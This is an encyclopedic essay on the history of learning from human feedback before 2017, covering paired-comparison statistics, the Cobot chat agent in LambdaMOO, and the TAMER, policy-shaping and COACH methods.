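# Preference-based reinforcement learning and human rating practice before 2017

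## Learning from human feedback and the question of its origins

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare or rate samples of the output, a second model learns from those judgments to score new samples, and further training pushes the system towards output that scores well. The method is best known for its use in language models, which generate text by predicting the next piece of it. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in late 2022, it said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described RLHF as the main way developers adjusted language models before release, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among its users.

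People trained machines on human judgments long before ChatGPT. Before 2017, researchers let people reward robots and game-playing programs, search companies paid people to grade results, news sites tuned their front pages to readers' clicks, and some builders of dialogue systems trained them to satisfy users. Few of these people were safety-motivated researchers, meaning people whose stated reason for the work was to keep advanced AI systems doing what humans want. But safety-motivated researchers had a large part in bringing RLHF to language models, which raises the question of whether the older traditions would have brought human feedback to language models without them.

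### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains the terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward function assigns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the system uses to pick its next action. A sensible policy here would be to heat whenever the room is below 70°F. The thermostat starts with a random policy, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the system settles into the choices that earned reward. The sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory.

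Reward describes a single moment. The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from there onwards if it keeps following its policy, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ:

value = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a room that is in range and stays there forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A room that first needs two steps of heating has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, although its current reward is zero. This matters for human feedback because a person who presses a "good" button may be judging the present moment or predicting where the behavior will lead. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods of learning from approval partly by which of these their designers assumed.

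Someone has to write the reward function for a reinforcement learning system. A thermostat's takes one line, and a video game's score can serve as one. For much of what people want from a machine, nobody knows how to write it. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the results side by side. A reader can say which poem is better, but no programmer could write down the rule for deciding. A reward based on counting rhymes would teach the system to rhyme, even if its poems were no longer about the goldfish.

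Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still improve the athlete's performance by commenting on it. Learning from feedback relies on this ability to judge what one cannot do, and the ability has limits. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

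### What a person can tell a machine

The simplest form of human feedback is a single number expressing approval or disapproval. In interactive shaping, a person watches the system act and trains it live by pressing a button. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which the buttons gave +0.5 or −0.5 and silence counted as zero. The system learned useful behavior when the trainer was consistent and did worse otherwise. Silence is also hard to interpret. In another experiment, researchers told trainers in some cases that silence would mean approval and in others that it would mean disapproval, and the system had to adjust its interpretation to match.

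Graded ratings score a finished output, for example from 1 for very poor to 5 for excellent. Companies often collect them from raters, who are paid to judge a system's outputs under written instructions. A rating carries more information than a button press, but it depends on each rater's own idea of what a 3 means.

A pairwise comparison asks only which of two outputs is better. As Lambert points out, two wrong answers still make a useful pair if one is less wrong. Developers sometimes also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work on the chatbot Claude, but reduced each rating to a plain choice before training. Preference-based RL learns from comparisons of states, actions or trajectories instead of numerical rewards. In robotics and games, people usually compare trajectories, which are stretches of behavior. A trainer who compares trajectories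 gives far fewer judgments than one who reacts to every action, though each judgment may take longer because the trainer has to watch both first.

Clicks are feedback that people give without meaning to. They cost almost nothing to collect, but a click shows only that something drew a reader, and the system learns nothing about the headlines it did not show. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, in which the system receives a context, picks one option and learns only how that option did. Lambert warns that designers adopt proxies such as time spent on a page without asking how the measure will behave once a system trains on it.

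With demonstrations, a person does the task and the system copies. Engineers taught a small drone to fly along forest trails using pictures from cameras worn by a hiker, each labeled with the direction the hiker walked. Copying often works, but small mistakes lead the system into situations the demonstrator never met, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger mistakes. Corrections address this problem. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the system acts and a person supplies the right action for the situations it reaches. In later work, people blocked a system's catastrophic actions, and the system learned from the blocks.

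Training a language model on answers that people wrote is also learning from demonstrations. It uses human skill but no human judgment of the model's output, and the historical question depends on this distinction.

### Turning comparisons into scores

RL needs a number, and a comparison yields only a winner. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one item. If A has the score r_A and B has the score r_B, then

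P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so a program has to infer the scores from the choices. It starts with arbitrary scores, uses the formula to calculate the probability of each choice people made, and adjusts the scores to raise those probabilities. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the calculated probability of the option people chose. If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. A neural network that computes the scores from the text can also score text that no person has judged. The trained network is a reward model, a reward function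 learned from human judgments instead of written by a programmer.

All of this mathematics originated outside AI. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to use comparisons to build a scale for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. He observed that a judge shown the same two samples on different occasions will not always give the same answer. He therefore treated a sample's apparent quality as varying along a bell curve, and inferred the distance between two samples from the share of judgments in which one was judged better than the other.

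The same year, Thurstone applied this to moral opinion in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offenses and had them underline the more serious offense in each pair. From the resulting scale he calculated that 83% of the students should think seduction worse than forgery, and 82% had said so. The fit was not always that close. When students compared homicide and rape directly, 56% called homicide worse, but rape ranked above homicide on the scale once Thurstone took the comparisons with all the other offenses into account.

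Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* traces the Bradley–Terry formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. Work on such comparisons then mostly stopped for about 25 years, until the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, perhaps without knowing of Zermelo's paper. Elo chess ratings are also based on it. Bradley came to the subject through taste tests. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) returns to an example from 1952 in which two tasters each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet's pork in one comparison out of ten, and the other chose it in seven. The combined results showed no reliable difference between the diets because the tasters' disagreement cancelled out. A reward model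 that learns one score from many raters can hide disagreement in the same way.

By 1976 a bibliography on paired comparisons had some 400 entries, with applications in food technology, marketing and sport. The formula at the center of RLHF was already available, whatever safety-motivated researchers later added to the method.

### Five ingredients

RLHF for language models combines five things, and an earlier system can have several of them and still lack the rest.

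1. A policy that writes fluent text. This is a language model that has already trained on a great deal of writing. The prompt serves as the state and the whole reply as a single action, so the problem looks more like a contextual bandit than like a long game. If the model could not write, raters would be choosing between two kinds of nonsense.
2. Human judgments collected at scale. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system whose recipe OpenAI reused for ChatGPT, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. Lambert puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.
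3. A reward model. Developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its next-word output with a single score.
4. RL against the reward model. The policy writes replies to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the RL algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.
5. A limit on drift from the original model. A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues its score too hard will find replies that score well and read badly.

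Developers usually impose the limit by subtracting a penalty, so that the policy trains to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for possible replies have moved from the original ones. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the original, leaving it less room to increase reward.

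### Four claims

"It would have happened anyway" can mean several things, and some are much easier to believe than others. Set out in order of rising strength, with each adding to the one before, the claims are these:

1. Somebody would have used human ratings or comparisons to train language models.
2. They would have done it with a reward model and RL.
3. They would have done it by about 2022, when InstructGPT and ChatGPT appeared.
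4. The method would have become standard in products.

It is a modest claim that ratings would have entered the training of language models in some form. It would be true even if a team had only kept the replies its raters liked best and trained on those again. A few solid cases of text or dialogue systems that learned from users' opinions, built by people with no interest in AI safety, would be almost enough to establish it.

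The prediction that developers would combine a reward model with RL is more specific, because there are alternatives that take less work. A developer can use a reward model to pick the best of several replies and never run RL. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, the developer trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Evidence for the prediction would therefore come from groups that, for their own reasons, both learned a reward function from people and trained a policy against it. The claim would also be stronger if RL worked better than its substitutes, since researchers who try many methods tend to keep the ones that work. Lambert thinks it does, but concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

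The timing is difficult because fluent language models came late. According to Lambert, much of the first work on RLHF for language models began between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which would have left anyone else about three years. The relevant questions are how far independent groups had got by then and how quickly methods moved between fields.

Whether the method would have become standard in products depends on money and opinion as well as research. Lambert recalls that even after ChatGPT many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and that groups building open models could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Without ChatGPT's success, the doubters would have had a stronger case. Search companies, however, already had raters, written instructions and budgets.

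For all four claims, work from before 2017 is cleaner evidence than later work. Casper and colleagues credit a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind with a key part in turning deep RL researchers towards human feedback, so anyone who trained a system on human judgments in 2019 may have been following the lead of Christiano's team. Earlier work is free of that influence, but it can show only that a method existed, and a method can go unused for a long time, as Zermelo's formula did for about a quarter of a century.

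## Cobot, a chat agent rewarded by its users

In May 2000 a group at AT&T Labs gave members of an online chat community two commands, "reward" and "punish", to use on Cobot, a program that shared their chat room. Charles Isbell, Christian Shelton, Michael Kearns, Satinder Singh and Peter Stone wanted Cobot to make unprompted remarks that users would find useful or at least amusing, and to learn from the users which remarks those were. The group's stated aims did not include the safety of advanced AI.

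### A program in the Living Room

The community was LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual mansion that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users moved between rooms and saw what others in the same room typed. Besides talking, they acted through commands called verbs. If Isbell, whose character was named HFh, typed "comfort buster", the others read that HFh comforted Buster. Users wrote most of the verbs themselves.

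Cobot had been in LambdaMOO since September 1999. It connected the way a person would and spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. As Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) describe in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, its first job was to count who did what to whom and answer questions about it, such as who a user's most frequent companions were or who behaved most like them. People addressed Cobot in about 3 of every 1,000 events in the room before it could do this and in over 50 afterwards, more than double the figure for the next most popular resident.

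Cobot could also chat. The researchers first wrote stock replies to common phrases. When users tired of these, the researchers added a search through a few long documents, including the manifesto of the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, and the script of *Planet of the Apes*. Cobot answered a remark with a sentence from these documents that shared words with it. The replies were often nonsense, but users seemed to forget those and remember the apt ones. One guest admitted having once mistaken Cobot for a person.

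Until then, Cobot rarely spoke unless someone addressed it. The researchers wanted it to start interactions itself, but they expected any hand-written rules for when a remark would be welcome to be inaccurate and soon out of date. They used RL instead, with rewards from the users.

### Nine actions and two commands

Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions:

- It could stay silent.
- It could start a topic in one of four ways: by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports, by announcing the same about politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or the politics section of the *Boston Globe*.
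- It could start a roll call in one of two ways. A roll call was a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announced a sentiment, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shared it joined in. Cobot took either a noun or a verb phrase from a recent remark.
- It could comment on the state of the room, for example by observing that it was quiet.
- It could introduce two people whom it had never seen interact.

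Because Cobot took its words from the newspaper or from recent conversation, the same action produced different text each time. But the learning algorithm dealt only with the nine categories. If users rewarded a well-chosen sentence from the politics pages, Cobot became more likely to quote the politics pages again, whatever the next sentence was.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time to send Cobot a positive or negative number. The researchers also counted some verbs that users already directed at Cobot, such as "hug" for approval and "spank" for disapproval, but gave them less weight. Cobot credited all feedback to its latest RL action. This caused errors because its older chat and statistics functions were still running, so a user who rewarded a funny reply was rewarding whichever of the nine RL actions had come last.

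Feedback also counted, at a discount, towards earlier actions. Knox and Stone (2014) report in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, and note that systems with programmed rewards rarely go below 0.9. At 0.7, a reward that arrives three actions later keeps about a third of its weight (0.7³ = 0.34), compared with almost three quarters at 0.9.

### One learner for each user

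Rather than pooling everyone's feedback into a single estimate of each action's value, the researchers kept a separate estimate for each user and combined those of the people present.

Isbell and colleagues had three reasons not to use a single learner for all users. Different people liked different things, so Cobot had to take account of who was there. A single learner could have treated each person's presence as a feature of the state, but with some 250 users the number of possible combinations was astronomical, and Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month. The researchers also expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training, and did not want them to decide how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

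For each user, the state described that person's social situation: how much they were typing, how many of their ten closest companions were present, which kinds of verbs they had used lately, and whether anyone had just held a roll call. One further feature was always on, to capture what the person liked regardless of circumstances. Cobot stored nine weights for each feature, one per action. A positive weight made the action more likely and a negative weight less likely. All weights began at zero, so the nine actions were equally likely at first.

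Because Cobot had a separate learner for each user, nothing it learned from one user helped it with another. Developers of RLHF for language models usually train one reward model on all the raters together, which makes far better use of scarce judgments but runs into the problem of Bradley's pork tasters.

### Combining people who disagree

The researchers cite a paper by Shelton, one of the team, for the way they learned and combined the users' policies. The paper, *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a hypothetical home entertainment system that picks television programs for whoever is in the room. Each resident has a dial for giving it feedback. If one resident habitually turns the dial twice as far as another, adding up the dial readings would give that person twice the influence for no good reason.

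Shelton's answer was to give each person present an equal total of votes. A person's votes over the possible actions in a given state add up to 1, and the person can also concentrate effort on the states that matter most to them. The policy is the weighted average:

probability of an action = Σ (effort × vote for the action) / Σ effort

with the sums running over the people present. Large and small rewards now count alike, but trainers can still bend the outcome. Suppose Ann wants only action 1, Ben wants an even mix of actions 1 and 2, and the two put in equal effort. If both vote as they feel, Cobot takes action 1 three quarters of the time. Ben can do better by rewarding only action 2, which brings the average to the even mix he wants. But then Ann leaves the room, and the system takes action 2 every time, which Ben never wanted.

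Shelton's algorithm therefore estimates each person's preferred policy from the rewards that different policies have received, and recalculates the votes whenever the group of people changes. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could get a better result by changing only their own. In one simulated test, two people rewarded an agent for going around two different loops. An agent that maximized the sum of their rewards would have gone around one loop forever and ignored the other person, whereas Shelton's agent chose a loop at random each time. All his tests were simulations in which people's rewards stayed consistent, unlike those of Cobot's users.

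### Five months of reward and punishment

The researchers first tried the learning version on a separate agent in a private room with a few friendly users, partly to find out how often it could speak before it became a nuisance. They then ran it in the Living Room from 10 May to 10 October 2000. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot took 63,123 RL actions, about one every three and a half minutes. Of these, 3,171 drew a reward or punishment, about one in twenty or 21 a day, from 254 different users. Speaking more often might have brought more feedback, but it would also have annoyed the people who gave it.

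Cobot's average reward fell as it learned, whereas a rise is the usual sign that RL is working. Isbell and colleagues do not think that users came to like Cobot less, and they give two other explanations. First, people in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action that delighted them in May could irritate them by September. The researchers planned to add new actions to keep Cobot interesting. Second, satisfied users stopped responding because they saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot or to punish its occasional mistakes.

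The second explanation has better evidence. The total amount of feedback, rewards and punishments combined, also fell, whereas increasing punishment would have raised it. The two trainers the researchers examined most closely gave feedback less and less often, although Cobot had by then learned what they liked. The logs cannot show whether users went quiet because they were content or because they had lost interest in training Cobot. For boredom with particular actions, the researchers rely mostly on their own experience of LambdaMOO, and they concede that the effect is hard to measure. Whatever the causes, average reward was a poor measure here, since it could be higher for a half-trained Cobot than for one that had learned its users' tastes.

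### Devoted trainers

Most users tried the commands a few times and then stopped. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback on 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 did so on 50 or more. A person who responded 20 times had judged each of the nine actions about twice on average, which is very little to learn from. For the great majority of users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to random.

One user, called User M, responded to 594 actions, almost a fifth of all those that drew any response. User M liked roll calls, and the policy that Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99. User S responded to only 69 actions but preferred comments on the state of the room, and the policy for S chose these with probability 0.38, against 0.11 if it had picked actions at random. For both users, the learned policy ranked the nine actions in almost exactly the same order as the user's average rewards. When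 M or S came into the Living Room, Cobot's actions shifted towards that person's favorites, and when they left, it went back to a more even mix.

The two trainers also illustrate Shelton's point about dials. M's feedback added up to 607.63 over 594 actions, or about 1 per action. S's added up to 105.93 over 69 actions, or about 1.5 per action, because users could reward the same action repeatedly. In a simple sum, each of S's judgments would have counted about 1.5 times as much as each of M's.

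For a few users, the learned preferences depended on circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and trained it there, showing different preferences from those P showed in the Living Room. These cases are suggestive at best, because some of the learned weights were small and the researchers' main check was that the patterns matched their own observations of the users.

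These results show that the algorithm followed the rewards. They are weaker evidence that the users were happier, since the researchers report no comparison with a Cobot that chose its actions at random and no separate measure of what people thought of its remarks. The researchers also say that nobody could realistically repeat an experiment in a live community. User M's consistent rewards for roll calls show that M liked them best, but M may not have wanted them 99 times out of 100.

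### What Cobot lacked

Cobot had no reward model. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), which introduced TAMER, criticizes Cobot for feeding people's signals into standard RL as if they were ordinary rewards, whereas TAMER learned to predict the signals. Peter Stone worked on both systems. The paper also cites Cobot as evidence that a trainer's standards change over time. A reward model could have kept supplying Cobot with predicted rewards after its trainers stopped giving feedback, although with only nine categories of action it would have had little to generalize from.

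Cobot also wrote nothing of its own. The part that learned from reward only chose among nine fixed routines, so it needed none of the limits on drift that developers now put on language models. At worst, pursuing reward could make it repeat a routine such as the roll call too often. Another part of the program produced varied and sometimes surprising text by searching long documents, but it never learned from reward. Training the search on reward would have required collecting rewards for individual sentences, and 21 responses a day from people with conflicting tastes would have provided little to learn from. The comparisons behind InstructGPT covered about ten times as many prompts as the number of actions that Cobot's users judged in five months, and InstructGPT's raters were paid to keep answering.

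The 2001 version of the Cobot paper won the best paper award at that year's Autonomous Agents conference, and a later robotics paper, *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, credits the project with showing that human reward could tailor an agent to individual people. Kearns and Singh were also using RL in a spoken dialogue system, NJFun, in 2001. On the question of whether human feedback would have reached language models anyway, Cobot is good evidence that people with no safety motive would think of letting users reward a program that talks, but not that they would have found a way to make those rewards shape the text itself.

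## TAMER and COACH, agents trained by approval and disapproval

Cobot had no set task, so it was hard to tell whether its users' rewards had improved its behavior. Other researchers let people train machines to do specific tasks, such as performing a trick or playing a game. By 2017 this work had produced two general methods, TAMER and COACH, which were based on different assumptions about what a person means by pressing a button for "good".

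### Advice, clickers and a virtual kitchen

In 1996 Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik developed a way for people to advise an RL system while it learned, by suggesting an action and the condition under which to take it. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, credit the two with pioneering the approach, but note that many such systems required people to write their advice in a programming or scripting language. In 2004 Gregory Kuhlmann and colleagues built a system for robot soccer that took advice in ordinary language, but only after people had labeled samples of that language by hand. Advice also requires people to explain what the system should do, and someone watching a machine often knows that it has just done something stupid without knowing what it should have done instead.

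Clicker training teaches animals without explanations. The trainer teaches the animal to associate a click with a reward, then uses the click itself as the reward. In 2002 one group tried this on a robot dog and another on a simulated dog, which learned sequences of several actions and linked them to verbal cues. Knox and colleagues point out that neither group measured its dog's performance against an explicit standard.

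In the 2006 experiment Sophie's Kitchen, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to train an agent in a virtual kitchen. They added the person's reward to a programmed reward for the task and ran standard RL on the sum. Trainers could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of 18 trainers rewarded the object, although the agent had never touched it. From this and from interviews, Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that many people were rewarding what the agent was about to do as well as what it had just done. Standard RL credits a reward only to past actions, so a trainer who rewards the bowl in the hope that the agent will pick it up may reinforce whatever the agent did a moment earlier.

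### Learning what the trainer approves of

Thomaz and Breazeal, like the Cobot team, treated a person's signal as one more reward from the environment. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, built a model of the person instead. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, and the first test was Tetris, the game in which blocks fall into a pit and complete rows disappear. Training went like this:

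1. A piece landed. While the next one fell, the trainer could press "p" for approval or "n" for disapproval, several times for emphasis, or do nothing.
2. The program described the move by how it had changed the board. It summarized each board in 22 numbers, most of them column heights and differences in height between neighboring columns. Another counted the holes, meaning empty cells with a block somewhere above them.
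3. A linear model multiplied each of these changes by a weight and added up the results. The total was its prediction of the trainer's signal.
4. The program compared the prediction with the actual signal and corrected each weight:

   new weight = old weight + α × (actual signal − predicted signal) × change in that number

   where α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning.
5. For the next piece, the program calculated the board that would result from every legal placement and chose the placement with the highest predicted approval.

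Suppose that all weights are still zero, a placement leaves two new holes, and the trainer presses "n" once, for a signal of −1. With α at 0.01, the weight for holes changes by 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02. The model then predicts slightly more disapproval for any move that leaves holes, even in positions the trainer has never seen. TAMER therefore has a reward model in the sense now used for language models. When the trainer gave no signal, the program did not change its weights, because the trainer might have looked away, or been satisfied and left.

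TAMER chooses the action it predicts the trainer would approve of most now, without planning for future reward. RL algorithms need to plan because programmed rewards tend to arrive late. In checkers, the only reward may come at the end of the game, and the algorithm has to work out which of many moves earned it. But a person who dislikes a checkers move usually dislikes it because of where it will lead. Knox and Stone reasoned that if the trainer has already considered the consequences, the agent does not need to. TAMER's discount factor is in effect 0, compared with 0.7 for Cobot. This makes TAMER a form of supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to labeled examples, and Knox and Stone wrote that readers should not see it as an RL algorithm.

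They also found that the agent did not need to try random actions, as RL systems usually do now and then in case one turns out to be better. A TAMER agent always took the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer disliked that action, repeated disapproval lowered its prediction until another action's was higher. This works only if the trainer knows which actions are good.

### Which action a button press refers to

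In Tetris, a trainer had time to judge each move before the next. When an agent takes several actions per second, the trainer can't do this, because the agent has acted again by the time a person reacts. Knox and Stone dealt with this in 2009 by dividing the credit from each button press among recent actions. They assumed that the trainer meant one particular action, and gave each recent action a share equal to the probability that it was the one.

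The probabilities come from how long people take to respond. For one of their test problems, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. Actions there lasted about 0.15 seconds. If a trainer pressed the approval key just as an action ended, the credit would fall as follows:

| Action took place | Part inside the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
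| 0–0.15 seconds ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.15 / 0.4 = 0.375 |

The latest action gets no credit, since nobody reacts that fast. If the model had predicted approval of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three older actions, the program blends these in the same proportions and gets 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.25. The trainer's press counts as 1, so the error is 0.75. The program then corrects its weights according to the blended features of the three actions. A single press therefore trains the model slightly wrongly on at least two of them. Over many presses these mistakes should mostly cancel out, because the actions that surround a good one vary.

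Knox and colleagues preferred a curved distribution for the delay, which rises quickly and then tails off. They based it on a 1984 study in which the psychologist William Hockley timed people's responses in visual searches. None of these distributions allows for trainers who praise in advance, as people did in Sophie's Kitchen. Knox and colleagues thought that an agent able to use such praise would do better, but they saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future. The written instructions for trainers, which Knox and Stone published online, warned against rewarding an action before it had happened.

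### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science. They practiced for about ten minutes and then trained an agent over ten games, which took about 15 minutes. Nobody told them how the agent learned, and the best trainer won a choice of vodka or a dinner out. Knox and Stone compared the average result with figures from other groups, whose programs had learned from the score alone:

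| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational RL | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead after three games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent play any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method, rather than the trainers, limited the agent's performance. The method made small corrections of constant size, which had also held back other Tetris programs. They also thought that the 22 numbers might be enough to describe an excellent way of playing but not to predict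 a person's approval.

The other test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car sits between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The programmed reward is −1 for every time step, so faster runs score higher. Each of 19 trainers first drove the car until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. Each then trained three agents for 20 attempts per agent, and Knox and Stone counted only the last two agents.

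For comparison they used Sarsa(λ), an RL algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action from the programmed reward. They tuned one version to do well over its first 3 attempts and another to do well over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for the first five attempts, after which they were about level with the second. Agents with the best five trainers consistently beat both versions, while agents with the worst five ended up somewhat behind the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

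The comparison slightly favors Sarsa(λ), because its 20 attempts do not include the 50 or more rounds of trial runs used to tune it. Even so, Knox and Stone concluded that a well-tuned autonomous learner reaches a higher peak if it has enough time, and that the main benefit of human feedback is a fast start. They could measure TAMER's performance only because both tests had a programmed reward, which also meant that nobody needed TAMER for them.

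### Adding a programmed reward

When a programmed reward exists, it makes sense to use it alongside human feedback. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, described the programmed reward as poor in information but flawless, and human feedback as rich but flawed. The programmed reward is flawless because it defines the task, whereas people have low standards, get bored and make mistakes.

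They took two reward models from the Mountain Car trainers, one from a middling trainer and one from the best of the 19, and tried eight ways of combining each with Sarsa(λ) over 500 attempts. One way was to add the model's predicted approval to the programmed reward and run RL on the total. Another was to leave the reward alone and let predicted approval influence only the choice of action:

action = the one with the highest (long-term value + weight × predicted approval)

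The weight shrank by 2% after every attempt, so after 100 attempts it was 13% of its starting value and the programmed reward had most of the influence. This was the best of the eight methods overall. Adding predicted approval to the reward, with the same shrinking weight, also worked. The worst method gave Sarsa(λ) the model's prediction as an extra input, which the algorithm had to learn how to use.

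With the middling trainer's model, several combinations did better than either TAMER or Sarsa(λ) alone, both over the whole run and at the end. Knox and Stone also ran Sarsa(λ) alone for 1,000 attempts, and it still did worse than most of the combinations that had beaten it in 500. The evidence comes from one simple problem and two trainers, and Knox and Stone reported only the best of several settings for each method. Using the model only to rate situations, not actions, helped very little. The trainers' feedback seems to have mostly indicated which action was better in a given situation.

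The method of adding predicted approval to the reward matters most for the history of RLHF. In 2010 it put a reward model learned from a person inside the reward of an RL algorithm, as developers later did with language models. But Knox and Stone used the person's feedback to speed up learning and then phased out its influence. Language models usually have no programmed reward that could take over.

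### Right or wrong answers, and a prosthetic arm

Any method that adds human feedback to a programmed reward has to decide how much one is worth in units of the other. In 2013 Shane Griffith and colleagues, among them Charles Isbell of the Cobot team and Andrea Thomaz of Sophie's Kitchen, proposed a method called policy shaping that avoids the problem. It treats each press as a statement that an action was right or wrong, made by a trainer who is correct with some probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" signals minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given situation, then

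probability that the action is right = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If the trainer is correct 80% of the time, an action with one more "right" signal than "wrong" has an 80% probability of being correct, and a lead of two raises this to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The system then multiplies these probabilities by the ones its RL algorithm learned from the programmed reward. A trainer who is correct only half the time always produces 50% and has no influence. Griffith's team tested the method on Pac-Man and Frogger with simulated trainers, who made errors at a constant rate, which people may not do.

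In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a simulated prosthetic arm, which responded to electrical signals from people's muscles. They wanted amputees to be able to adapt a limb to their own needs without technical knowledge. The only reward was a simple signal from a person, with no programmed reward, and they passed it straight to an RL algorithm, as the Cobot team had done. The algorithm was an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how well things are going. COACH, the main rival to TAMER, replaces the critic with a person.

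### COACH and the praise that stops

Knox and colleagues give the example of someone teaching a dog to touch a colored circle on a wall. At first the trainer praises the dog for walking towards the wall. Once the dog does that reliably, the trainer praises it only for touching the wall, and later only for touching it higher up. Behavior that earned praise early in training therefore stops earning it. TAMER handles this by learning continuously, so that newer signals gradually override older ones. It still models the trainer as having one opinion of each action at any given time, and that opinion can drift.

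MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran experiments on this point and found that the learner's current policy affects whether people respond to a decision with praise or criticism. They proposed that feedback resembles what RL researchers call the advantage of an action:

advantage = value of taking this action now − value of carrying on as usual

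Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, explain the advantage as a measure of whether an action does better or worse than expected. If a robot's usual behavior in some situation is worth 5 and it tries something worth 8, the advantage is 3 and the trainer is pleased. After enough practice the robot does this every time, so its usual behavior is worth 8 and the advantage is 0. A trainer who thinks this way stops praising the robot, although it is now doing exactly what the trainer wants.

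Cobot's most devoted trainers stopped giving feedback in much the same way. If an algorithm treats silence as a reward of zero, a trainer who stops giving feedback lowers the reward for good behavior, and the system may unlearn it. If it treats silence as an advantage of zero, the system should continue as it is. MacGlashan and colleagues gave this as one reason for treating feedback as advantage, along with people's habits of rewarding improvement and praising a familiar success less each time.

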